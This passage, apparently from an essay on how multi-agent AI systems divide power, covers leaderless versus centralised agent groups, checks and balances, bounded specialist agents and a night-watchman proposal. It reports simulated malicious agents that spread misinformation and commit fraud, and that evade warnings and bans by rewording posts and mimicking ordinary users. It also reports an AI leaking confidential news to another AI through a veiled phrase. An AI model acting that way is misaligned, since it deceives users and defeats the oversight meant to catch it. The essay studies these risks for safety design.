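| Coordinator with some direct contact between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The contrast between 17.2 and 4.4 is weaker evidence for central control than it looks, because the independent agents had no way to check one another. The figure for decentralised agents is 7.8, much closer to the centralised one. Error amplification here also includes the extra computation that coordination failures cause, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the corresponding increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Once they accounted for other features of coordination, error amplification did not significantly predict success. Decentralised groups completed slightly more tasks than centralised ones.

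Decentralisation can also make a hostile group more effective. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network and an online market, each with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones. In some runs, a leader assigned tasks to the malicious agents. In others, they coordinated without one by watching and imitating one another.

The leaderless groups attracted more likes and reposts for misinformation and made more money from fraud. Ren and colleagues attribute this to their wider range of tactics, since agents under a leader tended to behave alike. When the platform put warnings on the malicious agents' posts, the agents wrote new ones in more careful language. When it banned some of them, the rest imitated ordinary users, and the detector's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.3%.

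A decentralised group of malicious agents has no leader for a defender to remove. Honest agents might gain the same advantage by defending a network without a leader. But the malicious agents all had the same goal, so they had no reason to betray one another over the proceeds. They also ran on a small language model, and a more capable leader might have directed the group better.

These experiments don't measure political stability. Huang, Zhou and Kim measured how well groups completed tasks, and Ren measured how much harm one group did to others. The researchers fixed each agent's role in advance, so no agent could overthrow the leader and take its place. A test of stability would have to let agents profit from taking control, then record how often they tried, whether the others could stop them and whether the group recovered. It would also have to include corrupt leaders, because a hierarchy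 that copes well with a faulty worker may have no defence against a faulty supervisor.

### Dividing power among many systems

Foresight Institute favours a framework in which many AI systems with different goals limit one another. Its model is the United States Constitution, which gives officials only the power they need for their jobs and sets institutions against each other. The resulting delays are deliberate, because avoiding tyranny matters more than making the best decision every time. Foresight Institute wants AI designers to apply the same priority by trying to rule out the worst outcomes instead of building one perfect ruler.

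Cryptography could help the participants check one another without handing their models to rivals. A developer could test its model on its own computers and send only the results to several evaluators, who could confirm that it met agreed standards without learning how it worked. Foresight Institute acknowledges that such methods are still too expensive to use on a large scale.

The framework works only while each participant is small compared with the rest. A small participant has reason to uphold the rules because it needs the others, but one with a runaway lead would have no such reason. The American example is also less decentralised than it appears, because the Constitution divides power within a state that has courts, police and an army. Rival states have no similar authority above them.

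Hidden communication could weaken the checks too. Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI system bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A person would probably have missed the meaning, but another AI system understood it and changed its recommendation.

### Systems of bounded agents

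Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, propose building capable systems from specialists with deliberately limited abilities and permissions. They regard a single general model as a central point of failure, because its useful and harmful abilities are hard to separate. In their design, one agent might plan, another write code and a third verify the results. No agent would have access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication all at once, because an attacker could trick an agent with all three into leaking the data.

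Someone still has to divide the work, but an all-powerful coordinator would bring back the problem the design is meant to solve. Hyland and colleagues therefore want coordinators to have narrow duties too. Several independent coordinators could check one another and refer dangerous decisions to people. Such a system would have less general ability for the same amount of computing.

That trade-off may be acceptable in a hospital or a bank, where the owner values reliability and the law can require limits. It is harder to accept in an arms race, since a developer that limits its agents may fall behind one that doesn't. Hyland and colleagues also acknowledge that systems of bounded agents remain vulnerable to collusion, Sybil attacks and capture. If one company owns every agent and sets every permission, the system is still centralised, and the limits on the agents don't constrain the company.

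### A night-watchman with a short list of rules

In 2026, Forethought proposed a central authority with absolute power over a few matters and none over the rest. The scheme, which Clark describes, is for colonies around other stars, where distance would make agreements with Earth almost impossible to enforce. Each spacecraft would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop colonists from violating property rights, creating suffering on an enormous scale or destroying the universe. It could also guarantee trade agreements with other colonies.

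The night-watchman would keep a decisive advantage over everyone else in its colony. It would monitor industry and any new superintelligent systems, and no spacecraft could leave without a copy of it. The colony could remain decentralised within the night-watchman's rules. The scheme therefore rests on the claim that decentralised systems need an enforcer, but it is designed to prevent that enforcer from becoming a general ruler.

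Clark lists several drawbacks of the scheme. The rules would be almost impossible to change, so a list of rules that was too broad could oppress people forever, and one that was too narrow might lead them to overthrow the government. The scheme would also prevent some people from living as they wished. And if all the night-watchmen were identical, one flaw could disable them all.

Using different designs would make it less likely that all the night-watchmen fail together, but more likely that at least one fails. Suppose there are 1,000 colonies and each design has a 0.1% chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 0.1% chance that all the night-watchmen fail together. If each colony has an independent design, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. One failure could defeat the scheme, because that colony could then send out spacecraft with no night-watchman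 aboard.
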